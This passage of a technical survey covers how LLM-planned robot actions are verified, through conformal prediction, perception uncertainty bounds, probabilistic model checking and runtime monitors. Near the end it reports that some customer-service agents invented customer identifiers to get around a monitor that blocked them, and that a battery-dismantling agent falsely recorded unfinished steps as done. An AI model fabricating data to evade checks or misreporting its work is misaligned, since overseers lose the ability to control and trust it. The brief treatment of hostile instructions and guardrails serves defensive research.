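*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) adds temporal logic to this approach. Its system, HERACLEs, takes an LTL formula whose propositions are sub-tasks in plain English. For example, F pen ∧ (¬pen U (drink ∨ apple)) requires the robot to deliver a pen, but only after it has delivered a drink or an apple. A conventional planning program, the symbolic planner, converts the formula into an automaton and selects the next sub-task. The language model then chooses the actions for that sub-task by answering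 a series of multiple-choice questions. In the experiments, each question had 17 options, such as going to the fridge or picking up the apple.

Calibrating each question separately would not be enough. If the correct action is in the set 90 percent of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, all three sets in a three-step mission contain it only 73 percent of the time. HERACLEs therefore calculates one nonconformity score per mission:

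score = 1 − (lowest confidence that the model gives to a correct action at any step).

A calibration mission in which the correct actions had confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 has a score of 0.4. With 19 calibration missions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, each set contains every action with a confidence of at least 0.30.

Suppose the robot must now take an apple to a desk:

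| Step | Highest confidences | Set | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to apple 0.81, go to fridge 0.12 | go to apple | goes to the apple |
| 2 | pick up apple 0.90, pick up can 0.04 | pick up apple | picks it up |
| 3 | go to desk 0.47, go to table 0.38 | go to desk, go to table | asks the user, who chooses the desk |

The lowest confidence in a correct action is 0.47, so all three sets contain the correct action and the mission succeeds. If the model had given the table 0.70 and the desk 0.22 at step 3, the robot would have gone to the table without asking. Conformal prediction limits such missions to 10 percent on average, because a mission goes wrong this way only if its score exceeds the threshold.

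A set can also be empty if no action reaches a confidence of 0.30. The definition doesn't ensure that the set contains the model's preferred action, although Wang and colleagues state that it always does. A robot with an empty set should ask for help too.

### When the mission guarantee holds

The theorem guarantees that HERACLEs will complete at least a share 1 − α of new missions if several conditions hold. Each mission must be feasible, and the symbolic planner must find a sequence of sub-tasks whenever one exists. The robot must carry out every action without error, and users must choose correctly when asked. New missions must come from the same distribution as the calibration missions.

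The correct action must also be on the list. HERACLEs builds the list from the robot's skills and known objects, so an object missing from the robot's map cannot appear in any option. An engineer could add "none of these" as an option and calibrate on some missions where that is the right answer.

A step may also have more than one correct action. HERACLEs assumes there is only one, though Wang and colleagues note that the method can instead use the correct action with the highest confidence. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a more cautious score that penalises leaving out any suitable option, so the robot asks about all of them instead of guessing which one the user wants.

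The proof also has a gap, because the calibration covers only one sequence of prompts per mission and HERACLEs can change the sequence. When it is unsure about an action, it first requests a different sub-task from the symbolic planner and contacts a person only if there is none. This reduces the number of questions for the user. But if the robot is unsure how to fetch a drink and switches to the apple, the correct action for the apple may fall below the threshold even if every set for the drink contained the correct action. One remedy is to calculate each calibration score from the lowest confidence over all the sub-task orders the planner might choose.

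This gap did not cause a shortfall in the experiments. Wang and colleagues tested 111 missions with models from 2022 to 2024. When the robot could not ask for help, its average success rate was 81.3 percent with Llama 2-13B and 89.7 percent with Llama 3-8B. With help, it met both targets:

| Model | Target | HERACLEs success rate | HERACLEs help rate | KnowNo help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 90% | 93.3% | 9% | 81% |
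| Llama 2-13B | 95% | 97.2% | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3-8B | 90% | 91.0% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3-8B | 95% | 98.1% | 24% | 71% |

KnowNo had to plan each mission from an English description, without the symbolic planner. Most of the difference seems to come from dividing the mission into small sub-tasks. In another test, where the robot had to deliver four objects, the help rate was 10 percent with one sub-task per object and 85 percent with a single sub-task for all four deliveries.

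The researchers collected 20 new calibration missions for every test mission, which a robot in daily use could hardly do. If the robot reused the same 20 calibration missions with a 90 percent target, there is about a one-in-14 chance that, in the long run, fewer than 80 percent of its missions would have the correct action in every set of candidate actions.

### Training a model to ask less often

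A robot that asks at every step can meet any target without being useful. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, fine-tune the language model so that more of its sets contain a single action. Ordinary fine-tuning increases the model's confidence in the correct action. CoFineLLM adds a penalty whenever the set contains both the correct action and a rival:

penalty = (highest confidence in a wrong action) − (confidence threshold).

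At step 3 of the apple mission, the penalty would be 0.38 − 0.30 = 0.08. If the correct action is not in the set, there is no penalty and the model only learns to favor the correct action. The confidence threshold depends on the model, so the software recalculates it at regular intervals during training.

Wang and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world with Gemma3-1B, a small Google model from 2025. The missions were written as English instructions without LTL formulas, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key. Before fine-tuning, the robot needed help at every step.

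| Target | Steps with a request for help, ordinary fine-tuning | Steps with a request for help, CoFineLLM | Missions completed, ordinary fine-tuning | Missions completed, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% |

At the 95 percent target, CoFineLLM reduced requests for help by about a quarter, and the share of missions with no request rose from 41.2 to 49.8 percent. The relative reduction was much larger at the 85 percent target, but only 7 percent at the 96 percent target, where the robot asks for help most often.

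The success rates were well above their targets, perhaps because a robot can often reach its goal by more than one route. If so, some missions succeed even when a set omits the action in the reference plan, so the robot asks for help more often than it needs to, and an engineer might do better by lowering the target. With the target at 85 percent, CoFineLLM completed 97 percent of missions and asked for help at 1 percent of steps. If 400 new missions succeeded at the same rate, with 388 successes, the binomial lower bound would be about 95 percent. The engineer could then make the same claim with far fewer questions, provided they chose the target before running those missions.

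Wang and colleagues also tested 80 missions with new objects and a smaller grid. CoFineLLM reduced requests for help from 11.7 to 6 percent of steps and completed 98.1 percent of missions. These results are encouraging, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover the change in objects and grid size. The researchers list only one calibration set and used it to adjust the threshold during fine-tuning, so a deployed robot should have a new calibration set.

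### Compliance with a rule and completion of a mission

RepV and HERACLEs both attach a probability to a robot's plan, but for different events.

| | RepV | HERACLEs |
|---|---|---|
| What the calibration labels describe | whether the interpreter judged a plan correctly | the correct action at each step of a mission |
| Who provides the labels | a model checker with a formula | people who work out the correct plan |
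| What the probability refers to | RepV's verdict on one rule matches the checker's | the robot completes the mission, with help when it asks |
| How it varies | each plan gets its own estimate | every mission has the same lower bound, 1 − α |

RepV can give a high probability for a plan that never reaches its goal, such as one that leaves the robot parked. A high probability can also mean that the plan almost certainly *breaks* a rule, so an engineer has to read it together with the verdict.

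HERACLEs can complete a mission while breaking a safety rule that its formula doesn't include. It uses a fragment of LTL without the "always" operator, so it can require an apple before a pen but cannot express G(pedestrian → X wait), which requires the robot to wait at the next step whenever there is a pedestrian.

An engineer can add such rules by removing forbidden actions from the list before the robot chooses, as SELP does. The calibration missions must use the same filter, because removing options can change the model's confidence in the rest. The mission guarantee then still holds if every mission can be completed with the permitted actions. The filter enforces the safety rule without estimating a probability.

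## Probability that the executed plan complies when sensing and the world are uncertain

A plan that passes a model check can still break the rule when a robot runs it, because the robot may misjudge whether a proposition is true or something may happen that the environment model leaves out. The check does not measure how often this happens.

### Holding still when the camera is unsure

The controllers that Yang and colleagues build with LLM2Automata have explicit conditions, so a vision model can test each one on a camera image. Their method for this, Automata2Env, uses Grounded-SAM, an open model that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes and returns a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.45 makes the proposition true, and one below 0.2 makes it false. Anything in between makes a new proposition, *uncertain*, true. Each controller state has a transition back to itself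 for this case, so the robot does nothing until it gets a clearer reading.

To see how reliable these thresholds are, the researchers ran Grounded-SAM on Argoverse, a public collection of driving scenes with known contents. Of the propositions it evaluated as true, 98.3 percent were true, and of those it evaluated as false, 97.5 percent were false. They take the lower figure, 0.975, as the minimum probability that a reading is correct if it is not uncertain. The model checker then tests a weaker claim than the rule Φ itself:

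(every reading that is not uncertain is correct) → Φ.

If this check passes, the robot can break the rule only after a wrong reading. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that it complies with probability at least 0.975ᴺ, where N is the largest number of certain readings in a run.

The researchers demonstrate the method on two tasks. In the first, a robot must cross a road, but only when the light is green. In one street image, Grounded-SAM mistook a red light for a green one with a confidence of 0.4, which fell in the uncertain band, so the controller waited. The run used five certain readings, which gives a bound of 0.975⁵, or 0.88. In the second task, the robot arm that removes only red blocks needed three readings, which gives a bound of 0.93. Both bounds are calculations, and the researchers did not measure how often either robot broke its rule.

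The bound for the robot arm has little support, because the theorem assumes that the validation images resemble those from the task, and 0.975 comes from street scenes. Even on streets, the accuracy of a "true" reading depends on how often the proposition is true. Suppose a vision model labels 90 percent of green lights and 2 percent of red lights as green. Then 98 percent of its "green" readings are correct if half the lights are green, but only 83 percent are correct if one light in ten is green.

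The uncertain band also misses some of the worst errors. Grounded-SAM returns a confidence of zero when it finds nothing, so a pedestrian it completely fails to detect counts as "false" and the robot does not hold still.

Waiting greatly weakens the bound, because each "not green" reading adds to N. After 100 such readings, the bound is 0.08. This is too pessimistic for the crossing rule, since a robot that mistakes green for red only waits longer. An engineer could count only the dangerous error, reading a red light as green. If the robot makes this error on one red image in 1,000, independently each time, it has a 9.5 percent chance of crossing on red when it checks a red light 100 times.

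Holding still when a reading is uncertain suits rules that forbid an action, but it can break rules that require one. The claim being checked allows readings to stay uncertain forever, so a response rule such as G(green → F cross) fails even if the light turns green regularly. Adding the fairness assumption G F (green ∧ ¬uncertain) fixes this. Rules with a deadline are also affected. One of the driving rules of Bhatt and colleagues forbids waiting on the step after a green light with no pedestrian, so a single uncertain reading at that moment breaks it.

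Doing nothing is also not always safe. In the crossing model, "cross road" is a single action, so an uncertain reading cannot stop the robot halfway across. With a controller that issues many small drive commands, it could, so that controller would need a rule for leaving the road before stopping.

### Taking another picture

Bhatt and colleagues have the robot look again until a perception score reaches 0.7. Each time, it rotates its camera, switches to another one or pauses briefly. On 50 real driving scenes, this raised the average score from 0.842 to 0.936.

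The score comes from CLIP, which assigns a confidence to each possible label for an object. The researchers calibrated it on about 3,000 labelled objects in 542 images from Carla. For each object, they recorded 1 minus the confidence in the right label. The score of a new object is the share of recorded values that are no larger than

c* = 1 − (second-highest confidence).

With this cutoff, the prediction set contains only CLIP's first choice, and Bhatt and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound on the probability that this choice is right.

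Unlike FMDP's plan score, this calibration includes the cases that the model got wrong. But like FMDP, it mistakenly takes the cutoff from the new case. Suppose there are two labels, CLIP's confidence in its first choice is spread evenly between 0.85 and 0.95, and that choice is right 60 percent of the time at every level of confidence. For a new object with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the cutoff is 0.9. The calibration objects that CLIP classified correctly all have recorded values of 0.15 or less, so they all count towards the score. The ones it classified incorrectly have values between 0.85 and 0.95, so half of them count too. The score is therefore 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, although the first choice is right with probability 0.6.

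An average score of 0.936 is therefore not a measured accuracy. In Carla, with the same threshold of 0.7, the robot identified 84.2 percent of objects correctly. The match with the earlier score of 0.842 on real scenes seems to be a coincidence. It is also unclear whether the score covers one object or a whole image, because Bhatt and colleagues define it for all objects in an image, but their formula handles one object at a time. If each of five objects has an independent 0.936 chance of being identified correctly, the probability that all five are identified correctly is 0.72.

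Retaking a picture can also let a bad image pass by chance. If each picture of a dark scene has a one-in-five chance of reaching the threshold, even though the pictures get no clearer, the robot has an 89 percent chance of accepting one within ten tries.

### Ten readings in one run

Suppose each reading is correct with probability 0.936 and a drive through a junction takes ten readings. The probability that all ten are correct depends on how the errors are distributed across drives.

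| How the errors occur | All ten correct |
|---|---|
| never more than one error in a drive | 0.36 |
| independently | 0.52 |
| mostly in poor light | 0.71 |
| all ten readings wrong, or none | 0.936 |

In every row, a drive has 0.64 errors on average. The first row is the union bound, 1 − 10 × 0.064, which holds however the errors are related. The second is 0.936¹⁰. In the third, 8 percent of drives are in poor light, where half the readings are wrong, and 2.6 percent of readings are wrong on the other drives.

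Yang and colleagues multiply the probabilities for single readings without stating that this requires independence. A shared cause of errors, such as darkness, does not make their bound too high, because it concentrates the errors in fewer drives and leaves more drives without any. The union bound gives a guarantee without assuming anything about how errors are related. For five readings at 0.975, it is 0.875, slightly below their 0.88. The difference is much larger for long runs, such as 40 readings, where the product is 0.36 and the union bound is zero.

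Correlated errors are much more harmful when a robot relies on repeated readings for safety. Suppose it drives only after three readings in a row show no pedestrian. If the errors are independent, it overlooks a pedestrian with probability 0.064³, or about one in 3,800. In the poor-light example, the probability is about one in 100, because three wrong readings in a row are common in the dark. An engineer who adds a second camera or a second reading should measure how often all the readings fail together, instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

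### Adding probabilities to the model

A wrong sensor reading does not always make a robot break a rule. A robot that mistakes a lamp post for a pedestrian stops unnecessarily but still complies. To find the probability that the rule holds, an engineer can use probabilistic model checking, which assigns probabilities to a model's transitions. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the first algorithms for LTL to the 1980s. PRISM and Storm are mature tools for probabilistic model checking.

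The simplest such model is a Markov chain, a finite set of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The standard calculation for a safety rule has three steps:

1. Convert the rule into a deterministic automaton with a permanent "broken" state, like the one for joining checked plans. It has to be deterministic so that each trace has exactly one run and its probability counts only once.
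2. Combine the automaton with the chain. Each state is now a pair, and the transitions keep the chain's probabilities.
3. Compute the probability of reaching "broken".

For the third step, let xₛ be the probability of ever reaching "broken" from state *s*. It is 1 if the automaton is already broken and 0 if "broken" is out of reach. For every other state,

xₛ = Σ P(s, t) × xₜ,

where the sum runs over all possible next states *t* and P(s, t) is the probability of moving from *s* to *t*. The tool solves these equations together. For a deadline of *n* steps, it starts with 1 for "broken" states and 0 for all others, then applies the equation *n* times.

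Other LTL formulas need an automaton with a different acceptance condition. With probability 1, a run through a finite chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that group infinitely often. Each such group either satisfies the formula or violates it, so the probability of compliance is the probability that the run enters a group that satisfies the formula.

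For example, suppose a pedestrian is present with probability 0.1 at each step, independently of earlier steps, and the robot misses a pedestrian with probability 0.064. Whenever it misses one, it drives on the next step and breaks G(pedestrian → X wait). As long as the rule is intact, each step therefore carries a risk of 0.1 × 0.064 = 0.0064. The probability of breaking the rule within 100 steps is

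1 − 0.9936¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.47.

An ordinary model checker would return only "false" and a counterexample. The probability also shows that the claim needs a time limit, because the robot breaks the rule with probability 1 if it runs forever.

A Markov chain can also represent errors that persist. Suppose pedestrians are still present in a tenth of all steps but stay for five steps on average, and the robot either sees a pedestrian throughout the visit or not at all. If the road is empty at the start, the probability of a violation within 100 steps falls from 0.47 to 0.12. The robot misses the same share of pedestrian steps in the long run, but each violation now lasts five steps on average.

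Adding probabilities can change whether a plan satisfies a response rule. The plan that waits for green and then turns left failed G(wait → F turn_left) when checked without probabilities. If the light turns green with a fixed positive probability *p* at each step, it stays red for *n* steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This approaches zero as *n* grows, so the plan satisfies the rule with probability 1 without a separate fairness assumption.

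The delay from holding still lowers the probability of compliance only if the rule has a deadline. If the light is green with probability 0.05 at each step, the robot gets a green light within 30 steps with probability 0.79. If a fifth of its readings of green lights are uncertain, the probability that it gets a green light it can use falls to 0.04 at each step and 0.71 within 30 steps.

If an engineer knows how often the camera fails but not how often pedestrians appear, a Markov decision process can model the system by leaving some choices without probabilities. A scheduler is one way of making those choices. The checker computes the lowest and highest probability that the rule holds across all schedulers. For the pedestrian rule over 100 steps, the probability of a violation ranges from 0, if nobody ever appears, to 0.999, if someone is present at every step. A scheduler can also control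 the light, in which case the lowest probability that the response rule holds is 0, which matches the ordinary check.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a long-running project that used these methods on mobile robots in offices and care homes. The control software repeatedly solved Markov decision processes to choose how to carry out tasks as the robots' maps changed. Model size limits these methods, but regular structure makes larger models feasible, and a study of Bluetooth analysed Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states. For models that are too large, statistical model checking simulates runs and counts violations, and the binomial bounds for pass rates apply to those runs. It works best for Markov chains and rules with a time limit.

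### Intervals instead of single numbers

The result of 0.47 is exact for the model, but the pedestrian rate of 0.1 and the miss rate of 0.064 would normally be estimates. If the miss rate came from 64 misses in 1,000 independent tests, its 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval would run from about 5.0 to 8.1 percent. The probability of a violation within 100 steps could then be from 0.39 to 0.56, even if the pedestrian rate were known exactly.

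An interval Markov decision process builds this uncertainty into the model. Each transition has a range of probabilities, and the checker finds the worst case over all values in the ranges as well as over all schedulers. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, use this for a car that must brake before a stationary obstacle. The car brakes only while its vision model, YOLO11, detects the obstacle, and detection becomes more reliable at close range. They build the perception model in three steps:

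1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin. To be 95 percent confident in 40 bins at once, each interval needs a confidence of 99.875 percent.
3. Widen each interval, because the detection rate changes within a bin and the interval covers only the average. The researchers fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes across that bin.

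Narrow bins need less widening but contain less data, so their Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider. Wide bins have the opposite problem.

In Carla, the researchers collected 181,000 detection results from 500 slow approaches to a parked car. They tested the braking system in 500 separate runs that began 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 runs, so the 95 percent interval for the true crash rate was 62 to 70 percent. The full method's ranges for the probability of safety contained the corresponding interval at every bin width. Ranges based on single estimates of the detection rates never contained the true value, and intervals without the widening step did so only for narrow bins.

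The 500 test runs give a more precise estimate than the model of how often this car crashes from this starting point, but the model lets an engineer reuse the detection data for other speeds, starting distances and braking rules.

The guarantee depends on the fitted curve changing at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does, and on errors being independent once the distance is known. The slow approaches produced roughly ten images per second, and images that close together are very similar, so the 181,000 results contain much less information than 181,000 independent tests would. The obstacle was also always a red Toyota Prius. If YOLO11 overlooked a differently coloured car throughout an approach, the danger would be greater than the model's estimate implies, because the misses would not be independent.

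### Checking the model in a new place

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a test of whether the intervals still apply after a robot moves to a new environment. The method first builds an interval model from data in the original environment and uses PRISM to find the lowest probability of success. It then uses data from the new environment to calculate a Bayesian probability that the error rates there lie within the model's intervals. The result is a two-part guarantee, such as "With probability 0.78, the model is valid here, and if it is, the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.58."

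Those figures come from a simulation in which a robot must reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The robot knows its own position but has only a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. In four data sets from the original environment, the robot succeeded every time, and the probability that the model was valid ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. In ten environments that shifted the estimates, that probability was zero.

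These ten were easy to tell apart from the original because even the smallest shift cut the success rate to 50.5 percent. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts that they could not clearly label as inside or outside the model. A shift that lowered success from 100 to 90 percent would be harder to notice but would still matter to a user.

The single figure for validity is also the median over all the small tiles into which the researchers divide the space. They chose the median because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But if a robot's errors changed only near the barrier, where they are most dangerous, the median could stay the same. A median therefore cannot establish that the whole model is valid, as the theorem requires.

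The choice of tile size had a very large effect on the guaranteed probability of success:

| Tile size | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 |

The robot was the same in each case. Large tiles group together positions from which it would move differently, and the guarantee has to hold for the worst of them. A low guarantee may therefore mean only that the model is too coarse.

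The guarantees may also be too high because of how Peper and colleagues build the intervals. Their printed algorithm splits the allowed error among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the 576 tiles, so the stated confidence applies to each tile separately. It also creates intervals only for estimates that occur in the data. With 200 samples per tile, an error that happens 1 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of never appearing in the data, and the model would then assign it zero probability. Giving the probability of every unseen error a small upper limit would fix this.

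### Learning the model from behaviour

The transition probabilities can also describe the robot's own choices. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a study that learned Markov chains from the logs of an app with thousands of users and then checked hypotheses about how people used it. An engineer could do the same with a robot whose language model decides each step. Suppose the logs contain 400 stops for pedestrians, and after 20 of them the robot drove on without looking again. The learned chain then gives a 5 percent chance of this happening after each stop, and about a 40 percent chance of it happening at least once on a route with ten stops.

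That figure is correct only if the choice does not depend on what happened earlier. If all 20 failures followed three stops in a row, there might be no risk on a route with ten isolated stops, but the risk at a crowded crossing would be far higher than the chain predicts. The engineer could add the number of recent stops to the state, but each state would then have fewer observations and a wider interval. A language model can also respond to anything in its recent input, so there may be no small set of states that captures everything relevant.

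*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for language-model agents in general. Its search terms included the names of enforcement systems such as AgentGuard. It describes runtime monitoring, which checks an agent while it acts, as the most mature form of enforcement, but monitoring's guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. A learned Markov model could extend a guarantee to a whole run if its states captured enough of the agent's history. The engineer would have to collect new data after each update to the language model or its prompt, because the old data describe the agent as it was before the update.

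## What the check cannot settle for open-ended instructions

People seldom give household robots requests as precise as driving rules. Suppose an owner tells a robot, "Tidy the kitchen and be careful with the old cups." A model checker can test the robot's plan only against formulas, so someone has to decide which formulas express the request. Some parts translate directly and others need propositions that the robot doesn't have yet, but "careful" may have no agreed meaning.

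### From the request to formulas

"Tidy the kitchen" can be written as a formula once the owner explains what a tidy kitchen looks like. If it means that the dishes are in the cupboard and the worktop is clear, the goal is F G(dishes_away ∧ worktop_clear). Without the G, a robot could tidy the kitchen, take the dishes out again and still comply.

| Part of the request | Possible formula | What someone must still supply |
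|---|---|---|
| tidy the kitchen | F G(dishes_away ∧ worktop_clear) | a place for each dish |
| don't break the old cups | G ¬old_cup_broken | a list of the old cups and a way to detect damage |
| carry the old cups slowly | G(holding_old_cup → slow) | the same list and a speed limit |
| be careful | none | agreement on what counts as careful |

The rules about breaking and carrying cups need new propositions. The owner could point out four cups, and an engineer could define "slow" as less than 10 centimetres per second. A robot can obey that limit and still knock a cup against the tap, so the formula covers only part of being careful.

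The owner may also have meant that the robot should never touch the old cups (G ¬touch_old_cup). If the cups are on the worktop, no plan can obey this rule and also clear the worktop. A model checker can find that conflict, and the robot can then ask the owner what to do. The checker can't determine which reading the owner meant.

Even people who watch the same robot disagree about whether it did what it should. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for physical machines, cites a study in which three people judged 30 simulated tasks. The judges passed 80, 63 and 41 percent of the tasks, so the most lenient and the strictest disagreed on at least 39 percent.

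For a rule without a formula, RepV would need calibration labels from people, and its probability would then estimate how likely those people are to judge that a plan complies. If seven in ten of them would call a plan careful, the chance that a randomly chosen one would do so is 0.7, and no further check would move that probability towards 0 or 1.

### Plans that obey the rules and do nothing

A robot that stays on its charging dock satisfies every rule about the old cups, just as the parked vehicle satisfied most of the driving rules. The engineer therefore has to report how often a plan meets both the goal and the safety rules.

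*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can follow its rules in most tasks yet complete almost none of them. The paper reports tests of software agents that carry out office and customer-service tasks by calling tools. In one test, GPT-5.4-mini, a small 2026 model, attempted 43 file and document tasks under AgentSpec, a monitor that checks each action against a list of rules. The model kept every rule in 40 of the tasks (93 percent). It completed only one task, and broke a rule in doing so.

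In their review, Dantas and colleagues recommend counting only tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely. One study of customer-service agents found that blocking up to 94 percent of unsafe actions left the share of such tasks below 5 percent in most settings. When a monitor blocked one approach, the agents often made up customer identifiers to try another. Nobody has replicated those figures, and the study used only two open models, so the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely may be very different elsewhere.

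A goal formula can also be too weak. For example, a robot can satisfy F G worktop_clear by sweeping everything into the bin. Li and colleagues describe an audit of simulated benchmarks that found this kind of mistake in a success test, which counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. They also cite an analysis of 413 failed attempts by one agent. In 79 of them, the success test required something the instruction had not mentioned, and in 19 it contradicted the instruction. Almost a quarter of the recorded failures may therefore be due more to the test than to the agent.

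Checking only whether the robot reaches its goal is no safer. Another study in the survey tested learned robot policies against temporal-logic rules in simulation. Policies that succeeded at more than 90 percent of tabletop tasks were still unsafe in 18 to 28 percent of attempts.

### Hazards that have no proposition

Suppose the robot puts a tea towel on a hot hob. If no proposition describes the hob's temperature, the trace is the same whether the hob is hot or cold, so no formula can distinguish the dangerous run from the harmless one. Adding rules doesn't help until someone adds a proposition for the temperature.

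A listed hazard can also occur without triggering its rule. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robots that handle objects over many steps, points out that a formally valid plan can miss what the user meant by "safe" if a rule's trigger doesn't fit the situation. For example, if the robot picks up a mixing bowl with two old cups standing in it, *holding_old_cup* may stay false, so the speed limit wouldn't apply.

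One option is to generate the rules from the scene. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which gives a trusted language model a few general rules, such as not blocking exits, and a map of the robot's surroundings. The model turns these into temporal-logic rules about the particular people, objects and places on the map. This removes the need to list every hazard by hand, but an object missing from the map can't appear in any rule.

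The other reply is human review. A reviewer can easily judge the rules on a list but may not notice that one is missing. It helps to compare the list with a written policy, but a kitchen has none. He and colleagues went through each written company policy clause by clause and checked that every enforceable rule about changing data had a formula. This took a few hours per set of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. Their audit still found rules that they had encoded wrongly and others that they had left out.

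### One misreading in the plan, the formula and the model

Suppose a language model misreads "old cups" as worn-out cups that the owner no longer wants. It writes a plan that puts them in the recycling bin, a formula that requires them to end up there, and a plan model in which they do. The checker returns "true" because all three contain the same mistake.

Li and colleagues warn that checks written by a language model can contain the same mistaken assumptions as the program they test. They also describe an agent that dismantled car batteries and kept its own record of the work. In one version of the harder task, 11 of its 13 failures were false reports of success, in which the agent listed screws as removed when they were still in place.

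An engineer can reduce the problem by giving the language model less to write. Fixed conversion rules can build the plan model, and an engineer can write the environment model once for many tasks. The plan and the formula can still reflect the same misreading of the instruction, and the usual remedy is to have a different language model translate the instruction into a second formula. If the two formulas differ, the owner can choose between them by looking at a run that satisfies only one and deciding whether it is acceptable.

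This remedy helps only when the translators make different mistakes. Suppose each mistranslates 10 percent of instructions, and they produce the same wrong formula whenever both are wrong.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| both translators wrong | 1% | 6% |
| translators agree | 82% | 92% |
| formula wrong when they agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Translators that share some errors agree more often than independent ones, but the formulas they agree on are wrong more than five times as often. To find out which column applies, the engineer needs to test the translators on instructions whose correct formulas people have already settled. On 200 such instructions, independent translators would both be wrong about twice, and the translators in the right-hand column about 12 times. Using models from two companies doesn't replace this test, because models trained on similar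 text may translate an ambiguous phrase the same way.

### A language model as the judge

Some hazards are obvious to a person but appear in no formula, such as pouring water into an upside-down glass. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, use a language model to look for errors of this kind before a household robot starts work. Their system has four steps:

1. A language model translates the task into an LTL formula.
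2. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, checks that the formula is well formed.
3. The system extracts the formula's atomic propositions.
4. For each action in the plan, a language model receives the propositions and up to five actions on either side. It decides whether to keep, move or remove the action, or to add a missing step before it.

No step tests the plan against the formula. Dantas and colleagues describe the method as LTL verification, but the logic only supplies a list of relevant facts. In the published example, the task "Heat water, add tea, serve" becomes

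F heat_water ∧ F add_tea ∧ F serve.

A robot that serves first and heats the water afterwards satisfies this formula. The nested formula F(heat_water ∧ F(add_tea ∧ F serve)) would preserve the order, but extracting the propositions from it would discard that order.

Grigorev and colleagues compared corrected plans with reference plans for the same household tasks. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical.

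| Version | Similarity | Order errors per plan |
|---|---|---|
| full system | 0.183 | 9.47 |
| without the LTL translation | 0.178 | 9.80 |
| without the language-model judge | 0.072 | 16.48 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the judge. The improvement also depended on which language model did the judging. The full system in this table used Claude. With Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model from 2024, the system made 15.12 order errors per plan, against 16.80 for the best alternative method with the same model. The order measure is also strict. It compares plans position by position, so one extra step at the start can make every later action count as an error.

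Replacing the model checker with a language model gives up the exhaustive search. The language model's approval means only that it found no problem, and its verdict may change if someone rewords the prompt. When it rejects a plan, it gives a reason but no counterexample that an engineer can replay. It also judges only one group of neighbouring actions at a time. If the robot opens the fridge at step 2 and the plan ends at step 30 with the door still open, no group contains both facts, but a model checker would find the violation of G(fridge_open → F ¬fridge_open).

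A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but its judgement would still be useful mainly for suggesting missing steps and hazards. An engineer could turn those suggestions into propositions and rules, and a model checker could then test every plan against them.

### New homes and hostile instructions

Every calibrated probability of compliance depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. A robot calibrated in 50 kitchens may enter one with glass cupboards and cups it can't recognise. A new task can matter as much as a new kitchen. Belcamino and colleagues' model solved none of the problems from unfamiliar domains.

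If an engineer can limit how many requests come from outside the calibrated setting, a weaker guarantee survives. Let α be the failure rate that calibration allows and ε the largest share of outside requests. Even if every outside request fails, the overall failure rate is at most

(1 − ε)α + ε.

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.10, the limit is 0.145. Most of it comes from the unfamiliar requests, about which the calibration data provide no information.

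A hostile user makes ε impossible to estimate. Suppose a robot mishandles 2 percent of ordinary requests. Someone who discovers one of those requests can keep repeating it, and the robot may fail every time. The failure rate then depends on that person's choices, so collecting more ordinary requests would not make the estimate more accurate.

A model checker's verdict covers every run of the plan model in the environment model, so it holds whether the plan came from a careful engineer, an error-prone language model or a hostile user. But the rules must come from a source independent of the plan. If the system translates them from the user's instruction, a hostile user can weaken the rules along with the plan.

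RoboGuard therefore does not give the user's prompt to the model that writes the rules. In tests with hostile instructions, it reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 percent to less than 2.5 percent. But it was much less effective against some kinds of attack in a later benchmark in Li and colleagues' survey.

### Checking each action before it happens

Checking during execution is the main way to handle incomplete models. A model checker requires a description of everything the world might do, but a runtime monitor requires only a record of what has happened so far and the effect of the next action. If a child unexpectedly walks into the kitchen, the monitor can respond even though no environment model predicted it, provided that the robot has a proposition for the child's presence.

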